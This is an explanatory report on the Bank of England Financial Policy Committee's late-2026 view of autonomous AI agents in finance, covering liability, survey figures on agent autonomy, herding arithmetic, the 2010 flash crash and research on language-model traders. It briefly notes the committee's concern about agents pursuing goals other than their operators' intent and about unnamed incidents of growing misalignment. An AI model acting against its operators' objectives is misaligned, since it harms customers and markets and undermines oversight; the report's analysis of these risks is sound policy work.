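# The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee on autonomous AI and liability in finance, November 2026

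## What the committee said, and how its view changed

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is the Bank of England committee that identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. It reports publicly on those risks twice a year, most recently in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November 2026. One of the report's newer subjects is AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal, such as placing trades or making payments, rather than only giving advice.

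The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) covers a meeting on 19 November and came out on the same day as the report. Members judged that the use of agents in "systemically important functions", meaning the parts of finance that everyone else depends on, "continued to appear limited". They also judged that safeguards "needed to keep pace" as adoption grows and agents get more authority. The committee accepted that customers could gain a good deal from agents, and it did not say that agents endanger the financial system today or ask anyone to stop using them.

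The committee was concerned about systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide vital services. AI agents might add to that risk through misalignment, which means pursuing something other than what their operators or the public intended. The committee also warned that even agents that work as intended could move deposits and investments faster than firms and authorities can respond, if many of them react to the same news in the same way.

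In the same report, the committee warned that financing for AI investment has grown very fast, in complex and circular forms that tie lenders and companies more closely together. It also warned that more capable AI is making cyber attacks a bigger threat to financial stability.

### What an agent does

In the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee described agentic AI, its usual term for autonomous AI, as systems that "plan and carry out multi-step tasks at machine speed" using outside tools and with little human oversight. For example, a customer with £20,000 in a current account might ask an AI assistant where the money would earn more interest. An ordinary chatbot compares rates and names a bank, and the customer then opens the account and makes the transfer. An agent could also read the balance, fill in the application, send the money,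 and check again next month whether another bank pays more.

Banks have moved money automatically for decades, for example through monthly standing orders, where the customer chooses the sum, the payee and the date. When customers use an AI agent, they choose a goal and the software works out which payments will reach it. That makes an unexpected payment much harder to sort out afterwards, because it could be a software error, a fraud, or the result of the agent following a vague instruction in a way the customer never pictured.

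Much depends on an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it may act without a person approving each action. If the customer must approve every transfer, there is a human in the loop, and the agent is not so different from an adviser who also fills in the forms. If the customer has given it standing permission to move the full £20,000, its transfers may go unchecked until the next statement. Financial firms have mostly been cautious about giving their own agents autonomy. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

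### Did the committee call for liability rules?

It did not. It named liability as an open question and said that somebody needs to answer it soon.

The committee said that questions of liability, accountability and redress "needed to be addressed rapidly to support safe use". Liability is the legal duty to bear or make good a loss. Accountability means being answerable to a regulator for a decision, whether or not one must pay for its results. Redress is how a customer who has lost out gets the matter put right. The committee did not say whether the customer, the bank or the company behind the agent should bear a loss. It proposed no change in the law and asked no authority to draft one. Business Quarter reported that the committee had "identified unresolved questions", which is right about the substance but omits the urgency.

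The remark is also narrow in scope, because the committee made it while discussing consumer agents, which act for a bank's customers. When members discussed agents that financial firms run for themselves, they talked about testing, monitoring and human involvement, but did not raise liability. They also left liability out of the headline judgements at the front of the Bank of England's record. It appears in one of the three paragraphs on agentic AI, in a document of 65 numbered paragraphs that covers bank capital at much greater length.

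The committee also wanted traceability, so that after a transaction it is possible to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. It said this was because weak arrangements could make failures harder to find and contain. The same information would matter in any dispute over a loss, since a bank and a customer would need to know whose agent made the payment and what it had permission to do in order to work out who should pay.

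The committee took up the subject after companies in other countries had launched consumer agents and some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. It did not give the banks' reasons. Security is an obvious one. Banks could also be keeping agents out because they cannot tell whether they might have to refund customers for the agents' mistakes.

### Who sits on the committee and what it can do

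The committee dates from the reforms that followed the global financial crisis (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024, *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*). It normally has thirteen members. Six come from the Bank: the Governor (Andrew Bailey), four deputy governors and an executive director. The chief executive of the FCA (Nikhil Rathi) is also a member. The Chancellor appoints five members from outside, and must first be satisfied that each has relevant knowledge or experience and consider any conflicting financial interests. The last member is a non-voting Treasury official.

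The committee mostly watches for risks and publishes what it finds. It can also make recommendations to the FCA, or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, on a "comply or explain" basis. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, a regulator that decides against such a recommendation must give its reasons in public. The committee can make general recommendations to other bodies too. Its strongest power is to give directions, but only on particular matters, such as the capital that banks must hold against losses.

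Mortgage lending shows how the middle power works. In June 2025 the committee recommended that the PRA and FCA aim to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new lending across the market. The regulators consulted the industry in April 2026 and published their final policy in October, more than fifteen months after the recommendation. Throughout, lenders were subject to the regulators' rules, not to an order from the committee.

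The committee has taken no formal step on AI agents. An annex to the November record lists its outstanding recommendations and directions, and none of them concerns agents or liability. A bank that ignored the November remarks would therefore break no new rule, but it would still have to meet every duty that the PRA and FCA already enforce.

Still, firms have good reason to read the remarks closely. Rathi and Katharine Braddick, the deputy governor responsible for prudential regulation, attended the meeting, so the people who run day-to-day supervision took part in the discussion. The committee stressed clear instructions for consumer agents and limits on their authority, and it said that firms should test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives "rather than assuming such alignment". Supervisors can ask a bank about these things without waiting for a recommendation. The committee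 said only that someone would need to assess whether safeguards for the system as a whole are adequate.

### How the view changed, April 2025 to November 2026

The committee published its first full paper on AI on 9 April 2025, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It identified four areas to watch: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, its use in financial markets, operational risks from the suppliers of AI services, and cyber attacks. At that stage the committee was mostly preparing to monitor these areas. MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025) reported that it planned to increase its monitoring, and quoted it on the "high degree of uncertainty" about how AI would affect financial services.

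A year later, at a meeting on 27 March 2026 (record published 1 April), members reviewed the four areas again, assessing how large the risk in each was, where it was heading, and whether the authorities had the data to monitor it. They found little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Firms were hardly using it for loan approvals, insurance underwriting, or core trading and investment.

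According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), a key reason for the low use was that firms found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict. They had concluded that the possible harm from using it in important tasks outweighed the possible gain. The system was therefore safe from this risk largely because individual firms were being careful in their own interest. The committee saw that better technology would change how firms weighed harm against gain, and that adoption could then speed up significantly.

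The committee also doubted that firms' own interest would be a reliable guide. A firm that uses an agent keeps the savings, while some of the costs may fall on others, for example through more payment fraud or markets more prone to sharp moves. The firm has little reason to count these costs, which economists call externalities, when it decides whether to go ahead. This is the clearest argument the committee has given for treating agents as a matter for public authorities, and it holds even if no agent malfunctions. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents further, with payments and financial markets as the priority.

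The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter that MPs published in mid-April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports her reply that the Bank was already running scenario exercises and simulations, including work with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading. Both sides had a point, because the Bank was studying the problem but neither it nor the Financial Policy Committee had made a rule about it.

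Breeden went further on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. She argued that the financial system will probably become faster and more autonomous, with agents buying things for consumers and carrying out trading strategies. She listed who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards. She said regulators had not designed the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop each time an agent acts. She also raised some possible market controls. Breeden sits on the committee, but this was one member's speech, and the committee has not adopted all of it.

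The committee's July report, published a week later, was more reserved. It noted rapid recent progress, citing METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete without help. In early 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months; a year later it put the figure at around four months. The newest models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. But the committee's main conclusions from this progress were about cyber attacks, and the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) has the same emphasis. The committee called effects through other routes, including agents in payments and trading, "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative".

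Even so, the committee had now raised liability in one of its own reports. It wrote in July that payments by AI agents raise "new questions" about authorisation, traceability, fraud detection and liability. It cited the International Monetary Fund's point that AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different results, whereas payment systems must produce predictable and legally certain outcomes. Bank staff were studying payments and trading by agents in more depth. The committee set no deadline for answers on liability.

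The committee's tone was more urgent by November, although its estimate of how widely finance uses agents had barely changed. In March it had seen little evidence of use that would present systemic risk, and in November use in important functions still appeared limited. But the technology and its record of behaviour had changed. The committee said recent incidents had shown the risk of misalignment growing as agents, alone or in groups, take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It concluded that firms need strong controls on what agents can reach, close monitoring, and rigorous testing of models, including by specialists such as the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI.

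In its record, the committee did not name the incidents or say that any of them had happened at a bank or disturbed a market. They are evidence about agents in general, and similar incidents may or may not occur in finance. The committee discussed them under operational risk, at a joint session with the Bank's committees for prudential regulation and financial market infrastructure, and took up consumer agents and liability as a separate item. The arrival of consumer agents abroad, rather than the incidents, was the more immediate reason for its call for quick answers on liability.

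The committee also had not accepted all of Breeden's June argument. It kept "effective human involvement" among the controls it expects inside firms, and said these controls would have to develop as agents become more autonomous and work at greater speed and scale. It did not say which decisions a person should still approve.

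## How much freedom financial firms give AI agents

Most of the public evidence on this comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the survey that produced the 2% figure for broad autonomy. The Bank and the FCA published it on 26 October 2026, a little over three weeks before the committee met. It is the fourth survey in a series that began in 2019. Participation was voluntary, and in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon encouraged all firms to respond before the survey closed on 31 July.

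DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The survey's percentages for agents are shares of those 105 firms, so each percentage point represents about one firm.

Because firms chose whether to take part, the results could be biased in either direction. Firms pleased with their AI have more reason to fill in a long form about it, while firms trying something risky have less reason to describe it to their regulator. The Bank and the FCA presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

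### The four levels of autonomy

Firms in the survey reported which of four levels of autonomy they had given their agents. The last column converts each percentage to an approximate number of firms.

| Level | What the agent may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Help a person to decide | 80% | 84 |
| Action within set limits | Carry out actions under rules the firm fixed in advance | 46% | 48 |
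| Conditional autonomy | Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have several agents and give each a different amount of freedom. An insurer that used one agent to summarise claims for its staff and another to file documents by a fixed rule would count at the first two levels. The share of firms with any agent was also 80%, so nearly every firm with agents has at least one that supports a person's decisions.

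That top figure is too high if an agent must be able to act, because it includes firms whose agents only make recommendations. At least 46% of the firms had an agent that could take action, and the share could be as high as 70% if no firm reported more than one of the three upper levels.

To see how the levels differ, suppose an investment firm holds £200,000 in cash for a client who has just sold some shares.

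With decision support, the agent reads the client's file, compares rates, and recommends moving £150,000 into a money market fund, a low-risk fund that makes short-term loans to governments and companies. An employee then enters the order or rejects the recommendation. If the agent has misread the file, the employee may notice the mistake before any money moves.

With set limits, the firm has written a rule that on Fridays the agent should move any balance above £50,000 into one named fund. The agent moves the £150,000 without asking anyone. People still made the decision, but they made it months earlier for every client at once, and could not have known that this client would need the cash on Monday to buy a house.

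Under conditional autonomy, the agent chooses the fund, the amount and the day, but the firm requires it to get approval for any transfer above £100,000. It must therefore ask before transferring the £150,000. It could make two transfers of £75,000 without asking, unless the firm wrote the condition to cover split transfers.

Under broad autonomy, the firm gives the agent only a goal, such as earning as much as possible on the client's spare cash while keeping it available. The agent detects the share sale, picks a fund and sends the money. The next week it moves the money again because another fund pays more. An employee can read the log and may be able to switch the agent off, but usually learns of a transfer after it has happened.

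Conditional autonomy covers a wide range. If the firm in the example raised its approval limit from £100,000 to £10 million, its agent would almost never need approval, but the firm could still report conditional autonomy. Some of the 22% may therefore be close to the top level in practice. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July report on AI in retail finance, meanwhile uses its own "AI autonomy spectrum", so a firm's place on that scale does not determine which of the survey's four levels it falls under.

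### A share of firms is not a share of money

The survey shows how many firms have tried each level of autonomy, but not how much of finance runs that way. The result for broadly autonomous agents is 2% whatever the size of the two firms that have them. If they are small lenders, the effect on the financial system is close to nothing, but if they are two of the largest banks, a great many payments could be involved.

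The 46% also doesn't show how many agents each firm uses or what they do. It includes both a bank that lets one agent rename files by a fixed rule and a bank that lets thousands of agents update customer records. Broad autonomy doesn't mean the stakes are high either, since a firm might give an agent complete freedom because it can do little harm.

### Why the 2024 survey is not a baseline

The Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew on 118 firms. They reported that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The later survey also produced a figure of 2%, but this does not necessarily mean that nothing has changed.

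A use case is one application of AI, such as a model that spots card fraud. The 2024 figures are shares of all the use cases that firms described, but the 2026 figures for agents are shares of firms. If every firm had 50 use cases and exactly one of them was fully autonomous, the first method would give 2% and the second 100%.

The two surveys also covered different technology. A fraud model that blocks a card payment makes an automated decision, but it is not an agent because it performs one fixed task and does not plan. The 2024 figures included many such models, while the four levels in the 2026 survey applied only to agents.

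Even where the survey questions stayed more similar, the answers are hard to compare across years. The share of firms using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope had changed between surveys. Still, the technology firms use has clearly changed. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build most of today's agents on, made up 17% of use cases in 2024. Generative AI, a heavily overlapping category, made up 56% of reported systems in 2026.

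### Trading, payments and customer service

DIGIT reported that firms most commonly use agents for office work and writing software. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

This helps to explain the 46% of firms that let agents act within set limits. Since so few of them use agents for trades or payments, most of those actions must be others, such as changing code or updating internal records. The 9% may slightly understate how many firms are involved, though. If it is a ceiling for each activity separately, different firms may be planning to use agents for payments and for trades, and the share doing at least one would be higher.

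JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* article of 13 November. In the trade press, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) drew the same conclusion from the survey. Firms still automate trades, as they have for decades, with algorithms that buy and sell at great speed under instructions that people wrote. But the large firms do not leave the choice of what to trade, and why, to AI alone.

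Adoption is further along in customer service. In December 2025 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected the first consumer-facing uses to reach the market "in earnest" early in 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By July, 16% of firms in the survey were using agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% were doing so or planning to within a year. Firms are probably readier to take this risk because a wrong message can mislead a customer but doesn't move money by itself.

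Some uses fall between these groups. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the technology trade body techUK, describes agents that detect fraud in real time in contact centres, and AI systems that help investment firms with research and insurers with pricing. It describes these as live systems, not pilots. techUK has an interest in showing its members' products in use, but the examples show that some uses are hard to categorise. An agent that flags a caller as a likely fraudster makes no payment, but it may determine whether a payment goes through.

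### Why another survey found far more autonomy

A June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that works on the security of online computing, seems to contradict the British figures. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. So about 58% of all the firms had agents with some autonomy, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the British survey.

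Most of the gap could come from how the surveys use the word "autonomy". A firm whose agent acts within set limits could truthfully say in one survey that its agent has autonomy and in the other that it does not have *broad* autonomy. If the British survey had counted every agent that can act, its result would have been between 46% and 70%, with the other survey's 58% in the middle. The samples also differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the two surveys' findings conflict much less than their headlines do.

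According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, about 21% of firms in another global survey had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, and these were probably mostly fintechs, meaning young technology-based financial companies. They handled well-defined, repetitive tasks with specialised products that had regulatory rules and risk limits built in. If Britain is similar, the most autonomous agents are probably mainly at firms whose failure would do little damage to the wider financial system.

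### Is use in important functions really limited?

The committee's judgement that this freedom appears limited fits the evidence on trading and payments well. Few firms use agents in either area or plan to within a year, and some of the largest trading firms do not let AI make decisions. But firms' plans are a weak guide to future use. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, Reuters reported, yet by July 80% of the British survey's full respondents already were. Part of the difference may be because the survey defined agents more loosely, or because firms keener on AI were more likely to answer.

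The judgement is less certain for agents that work behind the scenes. A coding agent counts as a productivity tool, but it might change the code that runs a bank's payment system, and a bad change could stop payments even if the agent makes none itself. A survey that sorts agents by the job they do can therefore fail to show how much depends on that job. Operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems that firms reported, more than any other area.

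Firms may also not know exactly what their agents are free to do. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material (most important to the business), up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood such outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. A firm that relies on its supplier in this way may be repeating the supplier's description when it reports that its agent works within set limits. Although 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

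The survey covered only regulated British firms, so it could not count agents that technology companies offer directly to consumers, or agents at foreign funds that trade in London without being regulated there. It is therefore not evidence for or against the committee's concern about customers' agents.

A firm can also give an agent more freedom quickly. The 22% of firms with conditional autonomy already have agents connected to their systems and able to act, so they could move to broad autonomy by raising or removing an approval limit. That might take an afternoon, but the surveys have come two or three years apart, so to follow such changes the authorities would need regular figures for the number and value of payments and trades that agents start, and the share that a person approves first. These would be difficult to collect at present, because a payment that an agent makes through a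 customer's own login may look just like one the customer made.

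## How similar AI agents can deepen a market fall

Few financial firms let AI agents trade, so nobody has yet seen how a market behaves when many of its traders are agents. The committee is concerned about what could happen if they became common. According to the Bank of England's November record, members discussed "self-reinforcing interactions between agents" and judged that "individually intended actions could nevertheless produce destabilising collective outcomes". They also warned that "common responses to information or incentives" could make market swings larger. The record gives no estimate of how likely this is or how far prices might fall.

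The committee was describing herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time. Herding can do damage even when every agent works as intended. Selling a share after bad news may be right for one pension saver. But if ten thousand other agents decide to sell in the same minute, the saver gets a much lower price than expected, and so do the other sellers. A firm can't discover this by testing only its own agent, because the result depends on what other firms' agents do.

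### How the same news becomes the same trade

Suppose 40 investment funds own shares in a chipmaker, and each fund has an AI agent that can trade without human approval. A news agency then reports that the chipmaker has lost its biggest customer.

The agents are likely to interpret the report in similar ways if they run on the same foundation model. They may also use the same data or have similar instructions, since many firms would tell an agent to avoid large losses. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern on 16 November about traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Breeden warned in June that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to "the same prompts or triggers".

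If 30 of the 40 agents decide to sell, their orders arrive within seconds. The first few go to the buyers offering the most, and the rest have to go to buyers offering less. The price drops, perhaps by much more than the loss of the customer justifies. Human fund managers would read the news at different times and perhaps take advice, so their orders might arrive over several days, with new buyers coming forward in between.

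Traders then react to the drop itself. Some of the ten agents that kept their shares now sell, because they have instructions to do so after a loss of a certain size. Funds that bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell too, because their lenders ask for more security. This selling lowers the price again, which can set off more sales.

Some of this could happen even if people placed all the trades. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. If 40 fund managers read research from the same model, they may make similar trades by hand, though more slowly.

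### Why correlation matters more than the number of agents

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much similarity matters. Suppose there are 100 agents and each has a 10% chance of selling on any given day. On average, ten of them sell. The danger lies in days when the number is far above ten. The standard deviation measures how widely the number varies, and is roughly its typical distance from the average. Its square, the variance, has a simple formula when N agents each sell with probability p:

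variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. It is 0 if knowing one agent's decision doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always do the same thing.

If the agents decide independently, r is 0 and the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9. The standard deviation is 3, and more than 20 agents sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If r is 0.3, the part in square brackets becomes 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The variance rises to 276.3 and the standard deviation to about 16.6. An average of ten agents still sell each day, so a supervisor who looked only at how often agents sell would notice no difference.

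Even a correlation of 0.3 can mean that all the agents sometimes sell together. Suppose that on 30% of days they all rely on one analyst's note and make the same decision, while on the other days each decides alone. Each agent still sells on 10% of days, and the correlation between any two is 0.3, but all 100 sell together on 3% of days, or seven or eight trading days a year.

Adding more agents would not solve the problem. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is only 0.3% of the total, because unusual decisions mostly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, it is still 16.4% of the total, almost the same as with 100 agents. A market can therefore have many traders and still have too few buyers when the others sell.

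### How one fall causes the next

The first illustration covers only the initial wave of selling. A second one, also with invented numbers, shows what happens when falling prices cause more sales.

Suppose each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of k%. If bad news lowers prices by 2% and k is 0.5, the next fall is 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. Including the first 2%, the falls add up to 4%, twice the first fall. For any k below 1, the total is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − k).

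| Further fall after each 1% fall (k) | Total fall if the first is 2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 10% |
| 0.9% | 20% |

The total grows ever faster as k approaches 1. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, so a few more agents with the same instruction to sell after a loss could greatly deepen a fall in an already fragile market. If k is 1 or more, each fall causes another at least as large, and the selling continues until something stops it, such as a trading halt or investors who decide the price is a bargain.

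In practice k varies. It is probably close to zero on a normal day, when plenty of investors are willing to buy after a small fall, and higher in a panic, when fewer will buy. Similar agents could make a fall worse both by selling together at the start and by raising k.

This kind of loop can occur without AI. In its November record, the committee gives the example of leveraged exchange-traded funds in South Korea, which use borrowing or similar methods to multiply the return on shares. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return holds £200 of shares for every £100 of its investors' money. If the market falls by 5%, the shares are worth £190 and the investors' money has shrunk to £90. The fund now needs only £180 of shares to keep its promise, so it has to sell £10 of them while the market is falling. The committee said this type of selling can amplify falls in share prices.

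The committee reported something similar in shares of AI-related companies, which fell sharply after the US midterm elections. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The same kind of selling by hedge funds also appears to have contributed to a rise in the French government's borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited in all these cases, and the committee did not blame AI agents for any of them. But agents would be trading in markets where falling prices already force some investors to sell.

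### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-known market fall driven by automated trading is the US flash crash of 6 May 2010. Share indices were already down about 4% that day, amid worries about Greek debt, when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. They recovered most of that second drop almost as quickly.

The US share and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. They found that at 2.32pm a large investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

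High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster, although few buyers who would hold the contracts were left. Futures trading paused automatically for five seconds at 2.45pm, and futures prices began to recover.

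Meanwhile, many firms had set their systems to stop trading after sharp price moves. The systems stopped at about the same time, which took away buyers when sellers of individual shares needed them. Some shares in well-known companies briefly sold for a cent.

The crash supports the committee's point about systems that work as intended, because the selling program and the systems that stopped trading all followed their instructions. It is weaker evidence that similar agents deepen a fall. The fall grew largely because different kinds of program reacted to each other, and only the simultaneous withdrawal from trading looked like many systems making the same decision. Some accounts also name causes other than the selling program. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud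 and market manipulation in 2016.

None of the programs involved could read a news report or make a plan. Prices also recovered the same afternoon, so the crash is a precedent for a very fast fall but not for a disruption that stops the financial system from providing vital services.

### Do AI traders make the same decisions?

Researchers have begun to test language models (foundation models that produce text) in artificial markets. Agents can herd because they share information or a model, or because they copy what they see others doing. Neither requires collusion, in which traders coordinate on purpose. The experiments found strong evidence that agents make similar decisions, but mixed evidence that they copy each other.

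Song tested the effect of shared information in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*. The agents traded on the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, with the same cautious limits on risk, and could not communicate. Song varied only how many background documents they had in common. The average correlation between the agents' trades was 0.04 when they shared no documents and 0.41 when they shared all of them. Those correlations would give standard deviations of about 7 and 19 in the illustration with 100 agents.

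The shared documents made the agents more alike but did not consistently raise the average agent's profit. The experiment replayed past prices, which the agents' trades could not change, so it is evidence that shared information leads to similar decisions, but not that those decisions would cause a market to fall.

The models themselves can also make agents similar. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model from Meta bet on the answers to 50 factual questions. The correlation between two copies' mistakes was about 0.70. By the same arithmetic as the first illustration, the ten copies together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market they formed was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone. Using 40 copies made no real difference.

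Begin and colleagues traced much of this to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. It also raised the larger version's share of correct answers from 68% to 78%. A firm that picks the most accurate model could therefore end up with one that makes the same mistakes as its rivals' models.

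The numbers would probably be different in finance. The test questions covered common misconceptions, which many models may have learned from the same texts, and a factual error is different from a decision to sell shares. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Do AI traders copy one another?

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026), report a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, replacing the professionals with 32 AI agents. They ran it with four language models and averaged the results.

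The asset's price started at 50. If important news arrived, the asset's value became either 0 or 100, and otherwise it stayed at 50. When there was news, traders received private clues about its direction that were right 70% of the time. They could also see what earlier traders had done, and the price adjusted after each purchase or sale. A trader who ignored their clue and followed the majority was herding, in the narrower sense of copying others.

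In one version of the experiment, the traders knew when important news had arrived, while the dealer who set the price had to allow for the fact that earlier trades might be random. The price therefore moved too slowly, and copying earlier traders was sometimes the most profitable choice. The table shows the results from this version.

| What the trader did | Finance professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance on maximising profit |
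|---|---|---|---|
| Always followed the private clue | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the majority | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Something else | 42.9% | 2.6% | 33.9% |

Without the guidance, the AI agents never copied the majority, partly because they failed to treat earlier trades as evidence of the asset's value. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. One agent reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its clue was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy after a good clue and sell after a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account, the asset was worth 96 with a good clue and 83 with a bad one, so the best choice was to buy either way.

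When Hansen and Lee explained how to make the most profitable decisions, the agents followed the majority almost half the time. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm would have a strong incentive to give its agents this kind of guidance, and more capable models may use the evidence in other people's trades without being told to. The four models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the finding that AI agents herd less than people may already be out of date.

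The result also has limited bearing on the committee's concern. In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) noted that they defined herding more narrowly than wider discussions of AI do. They tested whether agents copy others, not whether the use of similar models makes markets move together. Two agents that ignore the crowd will still sell together if they get the same clue.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measured how far language-model agents' recommendations moved from their independent choices when they saw what other agents currently recommended. When the influence was weak, the effect was about nine times as large as in a well-known 2006 experiment on people choosing music, and when it was strong, four times as large. Models trained to reason before answering were less easily influenced.

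People and AI were given different tasks, so these multiples are only a rough guide. A likely reason for the contrast with Hansen and Lee's result is that recommendations have no rising price to discourage copying. In a market, buying what everyone else is buying becomes more expensive as the price rises.

### Would more varied agents steady the market?

One objection to the committee's concern is that real agents will not be copies of each other. Banks, pension funds and hedge funds have different aims, use different data and will give their agents different instructions. A pension fund that will not need its money for 30 years may want to buy the shares that a hedge fund has to sell.

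Variety among agents makes their mistakes less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a specialist, the correlation between their mistakes fell from 0.60 to 0.44. When they compared model families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. But in the illustration with 100 agents, a correlation of 0.40 would still give a standard deviation of about 19, compared with 3 for independent agents. Differences between firms' aims might reduce the correlation further, but this experiment did not test that. Those differences might also matter less in a crisis, because agents that value a share very differently would still sell together if their firms had all instructed them to sell after a 10% loss.

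Agents with identical instructions sometimes disagree. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had language models play investors in a fund who must decide whether to take their money out early. Staying becomes worse as more investors leave. The models all stayed when the fund's investments were clearly strong and all left when they were clearly weak. In between, when the right choice depended on what the others would do, the models formed different expectations and only some left. When each model received a slightly different private signal about the investments, however, their expectations became more alike and their decisions more consistent.

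Anand and colleagues also tested simpler programs that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading. When the fund had some risk of default, a few bad experiences led these programs to withdraw their money too often, even when the fund's investments were good. The type of AI made a large difference, and the language models in this test were less likely to rush to withdraw.

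Similar agents can also make a market work better. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. This was true for all three model families tested. Agents that have accurate information and agree about it can correct a wrong price faster. A sudden fall after bad news is not always a problem, since the old price may have been too high.

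The benefit depends on the information being right. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of research on AI trading, describes another simulation in which language models mispriced assets together when they read the same misleading commentary. More capable models acted more alike. Better models could therefore make small errors rarer but leave the market more vulnerable to a convincing false report, because fewer traders would take the other side.

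*Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 language models in artificial asset markets and found that markets could swing widely without any outside shock, even when they contained several different models. Some advanced models adapted to traders who follow trends, and agents that made more profit for themselves sometimes made the whole market more volatile.

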